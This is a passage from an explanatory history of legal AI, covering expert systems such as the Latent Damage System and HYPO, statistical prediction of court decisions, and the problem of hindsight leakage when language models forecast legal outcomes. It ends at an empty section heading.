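The Latent Damage System got further than either of these programs, because people could buy it. Damage from negligence can stay hidden for years, as when a builder lays bad foundations. English law generally gives the victim six years from the damage to sue, or three years from learning the relevant facts if that is later, with a final cut-off at 15 years. Phillip Capper, who chaired Oxford's law faculty, had written the first book on the 1986 Act that introduced the three-year and 15-year limits. He and Richard Susskind, who had just finished a doctorate on expert systems in law, turned Capper's knowledge into a program.

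Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, recalls that the user answered a series of questions about the case, much as a client might have done in a consultation with Capper. The program then gave the date after which the claimant could no longer sue and explained how it had reached that date. There were more than two million possible paths through the questions. Susskind says the program cut hours of research to minutes and that Capper freely admitted it often did better than he did. This is the builders' own account, but it is plausible for a task that mostly involves tracking dates and conditions.

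The program came out in 1988 on two floppy discs, packaged with the book *Latent Damage Law*, which the bookseller Wildy now lists as out of print. Susskind left expert systems at the end of the decade for simpler tools such as document databases, and later became known for his forecasts about the legal profession.

The law also changed. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Limitation and Professional Negligence*, explains that the lawmakers of the early 1980s were mainly worried about defective buildings. Within a few years the courts had stopped allowing most such negligence claims. In the 1990s the courts let clients sue their professional advisers for negligence even where the two had a contract, and the time limits became important in cases about bad advice, which Parliament had not considered. Somebody with Capper's knowledge would have had to keep revising the discs to reflect these changes.

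### Why the systems did not spread

In January 1990, Susskind reported to the Council of Europe in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* that returns on investment in the field had so far been low, except for American programs that assembled documents. In 2010, he acknowledged that rule-based systems had still made comparatively little commercial progress by the mid-1990s.

The main difficulty was that somebody has to classify the facts before a rule can apply to them. Berman and Hafner (1989), in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis*, note that an official could use a program to establish that a claimant has turned 65 and is due a pension, but not to resolve a dispute about whether an illness is disabling. They cite a British welfare rule that gave extra money to people "substantially incapable of performing normal household duties". One official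 might apply this to anyone who can't carry groceries home, and another only to bedridden people. If a program asks the user whether the claimant is "substantially incapable", the user still has to make the hard part of the decision.

The Latent Damage System has the same problem, because one of its time limits depends on what the claimant knew. O'Sullivan describes a 2011 case in which the former cricketer Geoffrey Boycott had bought a house jointly with a friend. His solicitor hadn't told him that the friend could end the joint ownership on her own, which she did just before she died. The court held that he knew enough for the time limit to start running, even if he didn't know that the solicitor had a duty to tell him. In a 2019 case, a woman knew that her mortgage brokers hadn't advised her on whether to remortgage, but not that they were supposed to. The judge let her claim go to trial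 and wrote of "a very fine line". The user of any program for these cases has to enter when the claimant knew the relevant facts, and someone who can do that correctly has little need for the program.

Cost was the next obstacle. Building a system took a lot of time from both an expert and a programmer, and Susskind thought the benefits were notoriously hard to measure. The expense also recurred because any new statute or appeal decision might require changes to the rules.

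Many potential buyers had reasons not to buy the systems. Berman and Hafner pointed out that lawyers who bill by the hour lose money when a program saves them time. Accuracy could also make a program unwelcome. Berman and Hafner report that some experts believed officials often misapplied the rules on compensation for injured workers, to the workers' disadvantage. If so, a program that applied the rules correctly would have increased compensation payments, perhaps beyond what the public was willing to pay.

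Legal expert systems did better where the incentives favored using them. At Harvard Law School, Project Pericles used an expert system to help represent poor tenants. Its lawyers didn't depend on hourly fees, and Berman and Hafner say they served more tenants and did so more effectively. Judges in British Columbia used a database of more than 40,000 past sentences, which showed the range for similar offenders and left the judges to decide the sentence. By contrast, a rule-based sentencing program for English magistrates never got beyond demonstrations.

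### Leith and the logic programmers

The best-known critic of these systems was Philip Leith, who had begun a doctorate on them. His examiners wanted more on logic programming, and he turned the extra work into a 1986 article, "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial group, defended the approach in the *Guardian* the following spring.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) again argues that the builders of legal expert systems mistook written rules for the law. In practice, he says, law comes out of a contest in which each side offers its own version of the facts and, when enough money is at stake, its own reading of the statute. Barristers he and a colleague interviewed valued knowing procedure above knowing legal rules, and one said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds it ludicrous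 to imagine two parties waving rival printouts in court. He also complains that the builders rarely asked what lawyers needed, and that the Alvey Programme, which spent £200 million of public money on British computing research, rewarded researchers for not asking.

By Leith's account, the logic programmers thought he was wrong on nearly every point. Their best answer was already in the 1986 paper, where Sergot and colleagues stress that they wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. That answers much of the criticism of their program, since barristers don't usually argue over a question like Peter's citizenship. But members of the group had made larger claims elsewhere. Leith quotes Kowalski's 1980 statement that deduction is the only intelligent way to process information, but a judge deciding which witness to believe needs more than deduction.

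In 2001 Kowalski conceded that logic programming had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". He was talking about its failure to replace ordinary programming languages, so Leith stretches the remark somewhat when he treats it as an admission about law. Leith seems right about why lawyers and judges didn't want the systems. But he goes too far when he suggests that the whole approach never had any success, because most of its success came from simple question-and-answer programs, which he dismisses as distant relatives of the expert system.

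### What survived

The most widely used descendant is tax software. The Legal 500, a publisher of law-firm rankings, described TurboTax in the mid-2010s as one of the simplest and most successful working systems of its kind. Millions of Americans use it each year to prepare a tax return by answering questions about their circumstances. It works because the task is narrow and repetitive, and so many people need it that TurboTax's maker can afford to update the rules every year.

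Governments also publish eligibility checkers, and the British government now has one for citizenship. It asks for users' date and place of birth and about their parents, much as Sadri's program did.

Other projects publish legislation as code. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, describes a series of mostly European projects that followed the Nationality Act program. A current example is OpenFisca, free software that began in France in 2011 and holds tax and benefit rules as formulas anyone can inspect. Each formula and rate has a start date, so a user can calculate a benefit under the law of a particular year, and an official can test a reform before it passes. Sergot and colleagues suggested testing reforms this way in 1986, and credited the idea to Layman Allen, an American lawyer who proposed it in 1957. Dated formulas make upkeep more orderly, but people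 still have to write each change correctly. A program can apply a mistaken version of the law to many people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

### Scoring the forecasts

The people who built these systems mostly made more modest forecasts than their reputation suggests. Susskind later wrote that in his 1986 doctoral thesis he had expected expert systems to be very useful for problems that are straightforward for lawyers but "hopelessly difficult" for everyone else. Tax software meets this forecast, though it needed a mass market to do so. He also couldn't see how computers could "at that time, if ever" show the creativity and common sense of a good lawyer. That statement can't be scored, because "if ever" leaves open whether they eventually would.

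Two forecasts in his 1990 report are firmer. He expected many future systems to fail because the organisations they were built for would not accept them. This happened, and the magistrates' program is a fair example. He also expected that by the mid to late 1990s the main question would be whether expert systems suited a firm's strategy. He was wrong about this, because most firms never got past the earlier question of whether the systems were worth the money.

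Some claims from the same period were bolder but no easier to score. Slaw's *r i p van winkle* (2014) describes a claim that lawyers might one day be negligent if they failed to consult an expert system. That claim can't be scored as right or wrong because its original wording was "may".

Berman and Hafner wrote that expert systems "should not and cannot replace human judgement" in legal decisions. "Should not" is a value judgement, so only "cannot" can be tested, and it has held up for the type of program they were describing. They also went further and said that no computer would ever pass sentence on a criminal, decide how much child support a parent owes or award anyone a housing allowance. The part about sentencing still stands, but the prediction as a whole has failed because computers in Norway now decide routine claims for the state housing allowance. Berman and Hafner had almost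 seen the problem. They observed that when officials apply a statutory formula mechanically, the result is the paper equivalent of letting a computer decide. Once a legislature has set such a formula, it is a small step to have a computer apply it.

The boldest forecast came from the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik, who gave his 1991 inaugural lecture at Leiden on whether computers can judge. According to Schmidt (2007), in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?*, he predicted that computers would eventually judge better than people and tentatively suggested the year 2984. He offered to bet on it, but by 2007 few people would accept, because he had since won a bet that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a serious game. His forecast about capability remains unresolved. Language models may already have met it, but that depends on what counts as judging better, and formalists and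 realists will disagree about that.

Van den Herik also predicted that if a computer gave flawless advice for three months, it would become the judge, whatever anyone thought about it. No court has run such a test, so the forecast can't be scored. Schmidt doubted it because people still held human chess tournaments after chess programs had become extremely strong. The comparison is imperfect, since people play chess for pleasure and usually go to court for other reasons, but it does show that being better at a task isn't always enough to take it over. Dutch law in effect required judges to be human, because nobody could be appointed without proof of good behaviour, but Schmidt gave this obstacle less weight because laws change all the time.

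## Case-based reasoning: programs that argue from precedent

Rule-based programs got stuck on whether a vague word covered the facts. One response was to have the program detect when its rules gave no clear answer. *Computer-Aided Law?*, by the computer scientist Philip Greenspun, describes a contract-law program by Anne Gardner that worked through an exchange of telegrams about a carload of salt. The program applied rules to the easy steps. When they didn't settle whether "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" was an offer, it set out both possibilities and left the choice to a judge or jury.

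A lawyer who reaches a question like that looks for a similar case. In *Modelling Legal Argument*, Kevin Ashley (1988) explained that lawyers do this because the law has general rules and countless particular disputes, but few intermediate rules that say what the general words mean. So one side argues that the dispute resembles a case where the rule applied, and the other side points out the differences. Ashley, who had worked as a Wall Street lawyer before turning to computer science, thought a program should argue the same way. He called his program HYPO.

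### HYPO and the door openers

HYPO dealt with trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner has tried to keep secret. Trade secret law has unusually few firm rules. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, states that "an exact definition of a trade secret is not possible" and instead lists six factors to consider, such as how many people know the information and what the owner did to guard it.

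Ashley turned considerations like these into 13 "dimensions". Each is a factor (a recurring fact pattern that favours one side), usually with a scale. One is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret, and the plaintiff's claim gets weaker as that number rises. HYPO held 30 cases described this way.

One of Ashley's examples is a real case that a federal court in Illinois decided in 1971. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, and it accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing its secrets. Crown had revealed the design to seven outsiders without asking them to keep it confidential. It had also told Kawneer about the pack while the two were discussing a possible contract. The table simplifies HYPO's analysis to three precedents and four factors. The first two factors favour the defendant and the other two the plaintiff.

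| Case | Owner told outsiders | Owner told the defendant in negotiations | Outsiders bound to secrecy | Defendant saved time or money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crown* (the new case) | Yes, 7 | Yes | No | No | To be argued |
| *Midland-Ross* | Yes, about 100 | No | No | No | Defendant |
| *Data General* | Yes, 6,000 | No | Yes | No | Plaintiff |
| *Space Aero* | No | Yes | No | Yes | Plaintiff |

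HYPO starts by finding the precedents closest to the new case. It ranks one precedent as closer than another only if the first shares with the new case every factor that the second does, plus at least one more. *Midland-Ross* and *Data General* tie because each shares only one factor with *Crown*, that the owner told outsiders. *Space Aero* can't be ranked against them because it shares a different factor with *Crown*.

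Next, HYPO looks for a case that each side can open with. The side must have won that case, and the case must share at least one factor in that side's favour. Kawneer can open with *Midland-Ross*. Crown has nothing to open with, because *Data General* and *Space Aero* resemble its own case only in ways that hurt it. The argument then has three steps:

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*. The owner there told outsiders and lost, so Crown should lose too.
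2. Crown distinguishes that case, because its owner told about 100 outsiders and Crown told seven. It adds a counterexample: the owner in *Data General* told 6,000 and still won.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*. The 6,000 outsiders had to keep the secret, and Crown's seven did not. Crown had also given the information to Kawneer itself.

HYPO then suggests hypothetical facts that would change the argument, hence its name. If Crown's outsiders had promised secrecy, *Data General* would share two factors with *Crown*, and *Midland-Ross* would still share only one. Crown could then answer *Midland-Ross* with a closer case that went the other way. In the full run, Kawneer could still cite other cases about disclosures in negotiations, so HYPO rated both sides' arguments as strong. A lawyer who saw this would know to look for a signed confidentiality agreement. After the facts had been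 entered, the whole analysis took a little over three minutes.

Crown lost, and the court relied on *Midland-Ross*. Ashley and his supervisor, Edwina Rissland, pointed out in *Compare and Contrast* (1987) that HYPO had picked the same case. The match is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because only a handful of the cases in HYPO's small collection were relevant to Crown's problem.

HYPO did less well on a dispute between the oil company Amoco and an employee named Lindley. Lindley had written a program for analysing oil wells, largely in his own time, and had signed a confidentiality agreement that didn't mention it. In HYPO's analysis, Amoco had the stronger argument, but the court found for Lindley, partly because the agreement was so unspecific. HYPO had listed that weakness as a distinction, but it had no way to give one distinction more weight than another.

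### CATO's hierarchy

Ashley's student Vincent Aleven built a successor, CATO, at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO dropped the scales, so a factor was either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts thirteen factors for each side. It also notes that the absence of a factor does not usually help the opponent. For example, a defendant gains nothing from not having bribed anyone.

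CATO's main addition was a hierarchy, with factors at the bottom, broader concerns above them and legal issues at the top. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which uses the hierarchy to test language models, gives a reason for each factor. A signed confidentiality agreement helps the plaintiff, for instance, because it shows that he took reasonable steps to protect his property.

These reasons let students argue about whether a difference between two cases matters. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent had made the defendant sign an agreement, while the new plaintiff had only locked doors and passwords. The defendant says this difference makes the precedent irrelevant. The plaintiff can reply, one level up, that locks and agreements are both efforts to keep a secret. The defendant can answer at the same level that an agreement creates a relationship of trust, which a locked door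 doesn't. CATO could produce both arguments but left the user to decide which was better. In a comparison with a human instructor, CATO taught effectively.

### Predicting one issue at a time

In 2003 Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley described a program that did predict a winner. Its method, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), first splits the claim into the issues in its legal definition. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that he tried to keep it secret, and that the defendant either got it by improper means or used it in breach of confidence. Each factor relates to one or more of these issues.

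If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, IBP predicts that side will win the issue. If they conflict, it forms a hypothesis and tests it against past cases. Suppose the plaintiff took security measures but also disclosed the information to outsiders, and plaintiffs won eight of the nine past cases with both factors. IBP retrieves those cases and hypothesizes that the plaintiff will win this issue.

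The ninth case counts against the hypothesis, so IBP looks for a difference that could explain the result. For example, the plaintiff in that case may have signed a waiver of confidentiality, which the new plaintiff hasn't done. If IBP finds such a difference, it keeps the hypothesis. Otherwise it makes no prediction on the issue. When no past case has the full combination of factors, it drops one factor and searches again. Finally, it combines the issues. The plaintiff has to win every issue the claim requires, while the defendant usually needs only one.

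On a collection of past trade secret cases, IBP predicted outcomes better than either its model of the issues or case comparison alone. It also beat standard machine-learning methods. Those baselines are tougher than always picking the side that wins more often, so combining legal structure with precedent seems to have improved the predictions.

However, IBP relied heavily on people, who had picked out the facts of each case after reading how it ended. The same was true of Fred Kort's predictions about the right to a lawyer.

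### Somebody has to read the cases

Coding cases by hand was also slow. For the *Crown* case, an attorney who knew the opinion wrote a summary, and someone then filled in structured forms describing the companies, their products, the secret information and the disclosure to Kawneer. Greenspun observed that HYPO's ability depended on Ashley's own choice of 13 dimensions and his formal description of 30 precedents. The reasoning that followed was fairly simple.

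The collection grew slowly. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a set of 172 expert-labeled trade secret cases that had served HYPO, CATO and their successors. After more than thirty years, the set covered only one small area of American law. *Automating Case-Based Reasoning By Analogy*, a walk-through of the prediction method IBP, describes a free version that anyone can download, but users still have to supply coded cases.

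Ashley had seen this problem in 1988. He wanted to connect HYPO to the commercial databases LEXIS and WESTLAW so it could pick the best of the thousand or so cases that a search might return. A person or a program would first have to rewrite those cases in HYPO's terms, a task he called "a sophisticated natural language problem".

Brüninghaus and Ashley worked for years on getting a program to recognise factors in text. Their program, SMILE, learned from text that people had already labelled. It did better when the researchers replaced names with roles, so that "Crown told Kawneer" became "plaintiff told defendant" and resembled sentences from other cases. SMILE could pass its factors to IBP, and the two programs could then predict a result from a short written summary of the facts. But SMILE was much worse at finding factors than IBP was at using them. This was hard to fix because there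 were fewer than 200 labelled cases for 26 factors, so some factors had very few examples to learn from. The 2021 work on search rules covered only one factor, whether the plaintiff had used security measures.

### Language models as coders

A language model can check a text for a factor using the factor's written definition, without needing hundreds of labelled examples. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used one model to write short stories about trade secrets, a second to check each story against the definitions of all 26 CATO factors, and a third to settle disagreements. This gave them nearly 8,000 labelled passages. A person checked 220 of these without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models on 217, or 98.6%.

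This figure probably overstates how well models would code real cases. The passages were two to four sentences long, and the researchers had discarded any in which the models couldn't confirm the intended factor. A real opinion is many pages long and mixes several factors, with the evidence for each scattered throughout.

Zhang and Ashley also looked inside three small models for signs of the factors. They trained a simple classifier to detect a given factor in a passage from the model's internal activity, and it was almost never wrong. But a program that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the result may reflect vocabulary more than any grasp of the law. In the smallest model, the best single signal for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best signal for "the defendant reverse-engineered it". A court would want to distinguish what somebody could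 have done from what the defendant did. The largest of the three models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a leading model might well separate the two factors.

Coding cases no longer seems to require much human labour. Machines can now label more text in an afternoon than experts labelled in three decades. Their accuracy on full opinions matters a great deal, but researchers can measure it by checking samples.

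The harder problem, which also limited Kort's work, is that lawyers mostly need predictions before a judge has settled the facts. A model could easily code the judge's opinion in the tile case, but before the trial somebody would still have to decide which facts to enter.

### Weighing facts and noticing new ones

Even perfect coding would leave the problem HYPO had with Lindley's program, which is that a list of conflicting factors doesn't show which side wins. IBP followed past cases with the same conflict, which works only if such cases exist. A later program, Matthias Grabmair's VJAP, used past cases to learn numerical weights for how strongly facts affect the values at stake, such as the owner's interest in his property. Its predictions were promising compared with those of machine-learning methods that gave no legal arguments, but the collection of cases was too small to conclude much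 more. More coded cases should improve such weights, but the weights can't be permanent, because each new decision may change how much a factor counts.

The list of factors can also be incomplete. Ashley asked what would happen if HYPO had no factor for confidentiality restrictions when it analysed *Data General*. The program would record only that the owner had told 6,000 outsiders and won, and every argument it could make would favour the loser. He suggested treating such a result as a sign that the program had something to learn. But a missing factor is only one explanation, because the court might instead have weighed the known factors differently or used another standard for judging arguments. Ashley thought these explanations were extremely difficult to tell apart, and HYPO couldn't do it.

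A language model can at least read the opinion, and courts often say which fact persuaded them. The task is harder when no court has ruled. Suppose an engineer pastes a secret formula into an online translation service. This may count as disclosing it to an outsider, or the service's privacy terms may have bound the outsider to secrecy. A model can argue either side very well, much as HYPO did for Crown and Kawneer, but there is no correct label for it to find until a court rules.

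### What the builders forecast

The people who built these programs were modest about them. Ashley did not forecast machine judges, which would have fitted poorly with his view that law has no "right answers", only competing arguments. He described HYPO as a promising prototype of a "Brief Writers' Assistant", which would find precedents and organise them into arguments. If this counts as a capability forecast, it has been met. Lawyers can now get a draft argument, the likely reply and a rebuttal from a language model, although the model may invent a precedent, which HYPO could not do. The forecast had no date, and its success is little evidence for HYPO's method, because language models do not use hand-built dimensions.

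Ashley wrote in the 1990 book version of his work, which Greenspun quotes, that AI's main short-run contribution "may be to provide intelligent access to our vast databases of information". That was a sensible guess, but because he wrote "may", it can't be scored as right or wrong.

Greenspun gave the sceptics' case as one of four possible views of the field: "Law is English. Computers do not understand English. Game Over." The second sentence described the computers of the 1990s and was not a prediction, so it can't be scored either, but anyone who assumed it would always be true was wrong.

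He also came closest to describing a fully automated court. One program would write the complaint, HYPO would argue the case, and an improved version of Gardner's program would decide who was right. If all of them worked perfectly, he wrote, "we could automate the entire legal system". The statement was conditional and at least partly a joke, so it gets no mark.

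## Statistical prediction of court decisions

Programs that argued from precedent needed people to describe each case in legal terms. Other researchers continued Kort and Lawlor's work and tried to predict who would win using very little law. Their best-known test covered the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2002.

### Six facts against 83 experts

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a contest between a statistical model and a panel of experts. For each case awaiting argument in a single term, both predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The team collected the predictions before oral argument and posted them on a website.

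The model used six facts about a case: the federal circuit it came from, its subject, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. The team's software built classification trees from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. A classification tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

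The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal decision in cases where the model didn't predict a unanimous Court. That term the Court heard two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one about the law school and one about undergraduates. The two cases had the same six features, so the tree predicted a vote to reverse in both. O'Connor voted against the undergraduate scheme but upheld the law school's, because of a difference that the six features didn't capture.

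The panel consisted of 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They predicted cases in their own fields and could read anything they liked. The model predicted 75.0% of 68 cases correctly, while 59.1% of the experts' predictions were correct. On the votes of individual justices, however, the experts were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% against the model's 66.7%.

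Feldman (2026), who analyses Supreme Court statistics, points out that a method can predict most of the votes in a case and still miss the outcome if it is wrong about the pivotal justices. In a 5–4 decision, for example, a forecaster can get eight votes right and name the wrong winner. The experts did worst on O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote.

The model's win was less secure than the headline figures suggest. The experts' score rises to 65.6% if we count their majority view in each case and leave out ties. Martin and colleagues also found a bug in their software after posting their first forecasts, and their results use corrected forecasts. The experts did much better than the model in the eight cases about judicial power, which mostly raised narrow questions of procedure. In one of these, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted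 a 5–4 reversal. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but legal knowledge would plausibly help most with technical legal questions.

### Two centuries of decisions

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model designed to keep working as justices came and went. The model is a random forest, which builds many different classification trees and averages their predictions. For each term from 1816 onwards, it was trained only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2% of about 28,000 cases and 71.9% of more than 240,000 justices' votes.

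The model's 70.2% accuracy should be judged against a baseline, the accuracy of a trivial method. Many lawyers predict reversal every time, because the Court had reversed in 63% of cases over the previous 35 terms. But for most of its history, the Court affirmed more often than it reversed. Katz and colleagues therefore compared their model with a rule that guesses whichever result was more common over the previous ten years. The rule got 67.5% of cases right, so the random forest was less than three percentage points more accurate.

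The comparison slightly favors the simple rule, because the team chose ten years with hindsight as the period that worked best for it. Over the last hundred years, the model led by nearly five points. But its performance against the simple rules dipped after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the period most relevant to anyone with a case before the Court now.

If the 2002 term was typical of recent decades, always guessing "reverse" would have been right about 63% of the time, while the experts were right 59% of the time.

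### Word patterns in Strasbourg

Both American models relied on people to code the features of each case. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, worked directly from text. The court decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The team selected 584 of its cases about degrading treatment, fair trials and private life so that the court had found a violation in half of them.

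Their software counted common words and phrases of up to four words, and grouped those that tended to appear together into topics. It then gave each topic a positive weight if it pointed towards a violation and a negative weight if it pointed away. In the cases on degrading treatment, a topic with "prison", "food" and "overcrowding" counted towards a violation. Another with "sentence", "imprisonment" and "release" counted against, which fits the court's usual view that a long sentence is not in itself degrading. The team trained the software on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until it had been tested on every case. The best version was right 79% of the time on average.

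The Irish Times ran the headline "Artificial Intelligence judges court cases with 79% accuracy", and the trade publication Legal Futures chose "The robot judge". But the researchers had said in their press release, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers". They thought the program might help people find patterns in cases, or help the court deal first with applications that seemed to involve violations.

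The researchers couldn't get the original applications, so they used published judgments, in which the court itself had described the facts. They acknowledged that the court might have worded the facts to suit its decision. The cases were also a small selection from the court's work. In 2015 it gave 891 judgments on the merits and turned away about 83,700 applications, so a program trained on judgments is of very little use for estimating a new applicant's chance of getting a judgment.

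### What 79% means

The 79% accuracy figure came from a set of cases in which guessing would be right half the time. A real court's decisions are rarely so evenly split. The table compares a program that is right in 79 of 100 cases with someone who always guesses the more common result.

| Cases in 100 with the commoner result | Guesser's errors | Program's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
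| 50 | 50 | 21 | 29 fewer |
| 66 | 34 | 21 | 13 fewer |
| 85 | 15 | 21 | 6 more |

The first row shows the test that Aletras and colleagues used. The second is close to the present US Supreme Court, where the side bringing the appeal wins at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman. The third is an invented court that finds a violation in 85 cases out of 100, and there the program is less accurate than a person who guesses "violation" every time without reading the case papers.

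The program's predictions of "no violation" would also be unreliable in the third court. If it recognised violations and non-violations equally well, it would wrongly predict "no violation" in about 18 of the 85 violation cases and rightly predict it in about 12 of the 15 non-violation cases. An applicant who received that prediction would still have a 60% chance of winning.

Using a set of cases with equal numbers of each result is a reasonable way to find out whether a program has learned anything from the text. But a lawyer can't judge from the program's accuracy on that set how useful it would be in practice.

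### Facts written with the answer known

It turned out to matter a great deal that the court itself had written the facts. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by giving the same programs two descriptions of the same cases, one from before the decision and one from the judgment. The earlier description was a summary of the complaint, which the Strasbourg court often sends to the government with some questions when it decides that an application deserves an answer. The court publishes this summary, usually years before the judgment.

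Researchers trained three programs on cases up to 2018 and tested them on cases decided in 2019. The programs were right in 79% to 92% of cases when given the facts from the judgment, but in only 61% to 67% when given the earlier summaries. The program that had scored 92% fell to 65%.

Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, because the earlier summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's. The judgments also provided slightly more text, but trimming it to the same length made little difference for the one program tested this way. Either way, a lawyer advising on a pending case has only the earlier information.

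In 2020, the programs got 60% to 65% right from the summaries. The court found a violation in 342 of the 509 cases, so always guessing "violation" would have been right 67% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to the programs because the researchers had trained them on equal numbers of each result, which kept them from learning that violations were more common. The year was also unusual in that accuracy with the facts from the judgments also fell, to between 56% and 62%, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

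In earlier work, Medvedeva and two colleagues had trained a program on a random mix of Strasbourg judgments from all years, and it was right about 75% of the time. When they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and was lowest when the two were ten years apart. They also got 65% on a balanced set of cases using only the judges' surnames.

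Most researchers in the field have not tested their programs on information from before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. Some of the others reported accuracy of 98% or 99%. Among the suitable papers that worked from text, only one reported accuracy above 70%. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) raises the same data problem for models of the UK Employment Tribunal.

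Most of these tests also leave out settlements. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that most disputes settle or otherwise end before trial, while most prediction studies cover only whether the plaintiff or the defendant won a judgment. Its own method follows the documents in each case as the parties and the court file them, and tests the forecasts on later cases. This is much closer to a lawyer's position. A client deciding whether to settle needs to know at each stage how the case might end, including the chance that the other side will make an offer.

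### Why a good predictor is not a judge

A program that correctly predicted 95% of pending cases would still not be deciding them, and its predictions would not bind anyone. If it predicted that the contractor in the tile case would win, the customer could not appeal the prediction, because it isn't a finding about his floor or an interpretation of "workmanlike". Martin and colleagues call their own model "essentially nonlegal", because facts such as the circuit a case came from are no reason for either side to win.

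A program that predicts a court's decisions also reproduces the court's mistakes, as D'Amato's computer judge would have done. If judges began to follow the program, its accuracy would rise towards 100%, but that figure would measure only how often they followed it.

Changes in the law also make prediction harder, as they did for Kort when the Supreme Court overruled *Betts*. Medvedeva and her colleagues built JURI SAYS, a website that retrains its model every month on new Strasbourg judgments. COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, a review of the site, says that it still has a "status quo bias" because it can only learn from past cases. Medvedeva and her colleagues firmly oppose using such systems in place of judges.

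Supporters of statistical prediction reply, with good reason, that lawyers have always predicted court decisions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes went further in 1897, saying that by "the law" he meant nothing more than prophecies of what courts would do. Clients pay to know whether they are likely to win, and if a program estimates this better than a lawyer can, refusing to use it mainly hurts the client.

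This seems right about advice, but it doesn't extend to judging. A judge can't learn what the law requires by predicting her own decision. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, conclude that a prediction can help a judge in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should then matter to her. The comparison is loose even for lawyers. Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers rarely give a plain "win" or "lose". Instead, lawyers warn that a witness may not be believed or that the law may change, and then go to court and try to bring about the result they want.

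In 2019 the French legislature prohibited the reuse of judges' and court clerks' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. People may still predict the outcome of a case in other ways, but the ban would cover a French version of O'Connor's classification tree, and probably of the experiment with surnames. It applies however accurate the predictions are, and the legislature might well object more to a more accurate profile of a judge.

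### Language models that may already know the answer

Language models create a new form of the hindsight problem. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet may include the result of any well-known case, so a test on old cases may measure memorization.

Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model's forecasts may still benefit from information about later events even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. The study therefore looked for leakage in the forecasts' scores, since suspiciously good scores can indicate leakage that the written reasoning doesn't show. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

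Leaked information can also be wrong. *TEMPO* (2026), which is about making models respect a cutoff date, gives the example of Carol Luther's claim for disability benefits. The model was supposed to use only information from before 4 June 2018. With one method, it produced six pieces of evidence, at least three of which described later events. One was an appeal ruling against her in August, but the recorded outcome was that she won. The model may have invented the ruling, in which case a filter that checks only for true later facts would miss it.

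*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard. It splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and estimates how much each one contributed to the prediction, so a leaked ruling that settled the answer counts much more than a leaked date that made no difference. A program then checks the claims and lets the model base its final forecast only on those that pass. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how heavily a task had relied on later information.

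A simpler test uses cases that nobody has decided yet. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so they couldn't have learned the results in their original training. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures of accuracy overstated how good they were. Newer models may do better, and they will need the same kind of test.

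Others have tried this on a smaller scale. *The Economist* and the forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited people to compete against language models on several cases from the same term. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (The National Law Review, June 2026) described giving three commercial legal products the papers in a pending case about police use of phone location data. Publishing before the decision rules out hindsight, but a single case can't show how accurate the products are.

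### Scoring the forecasts

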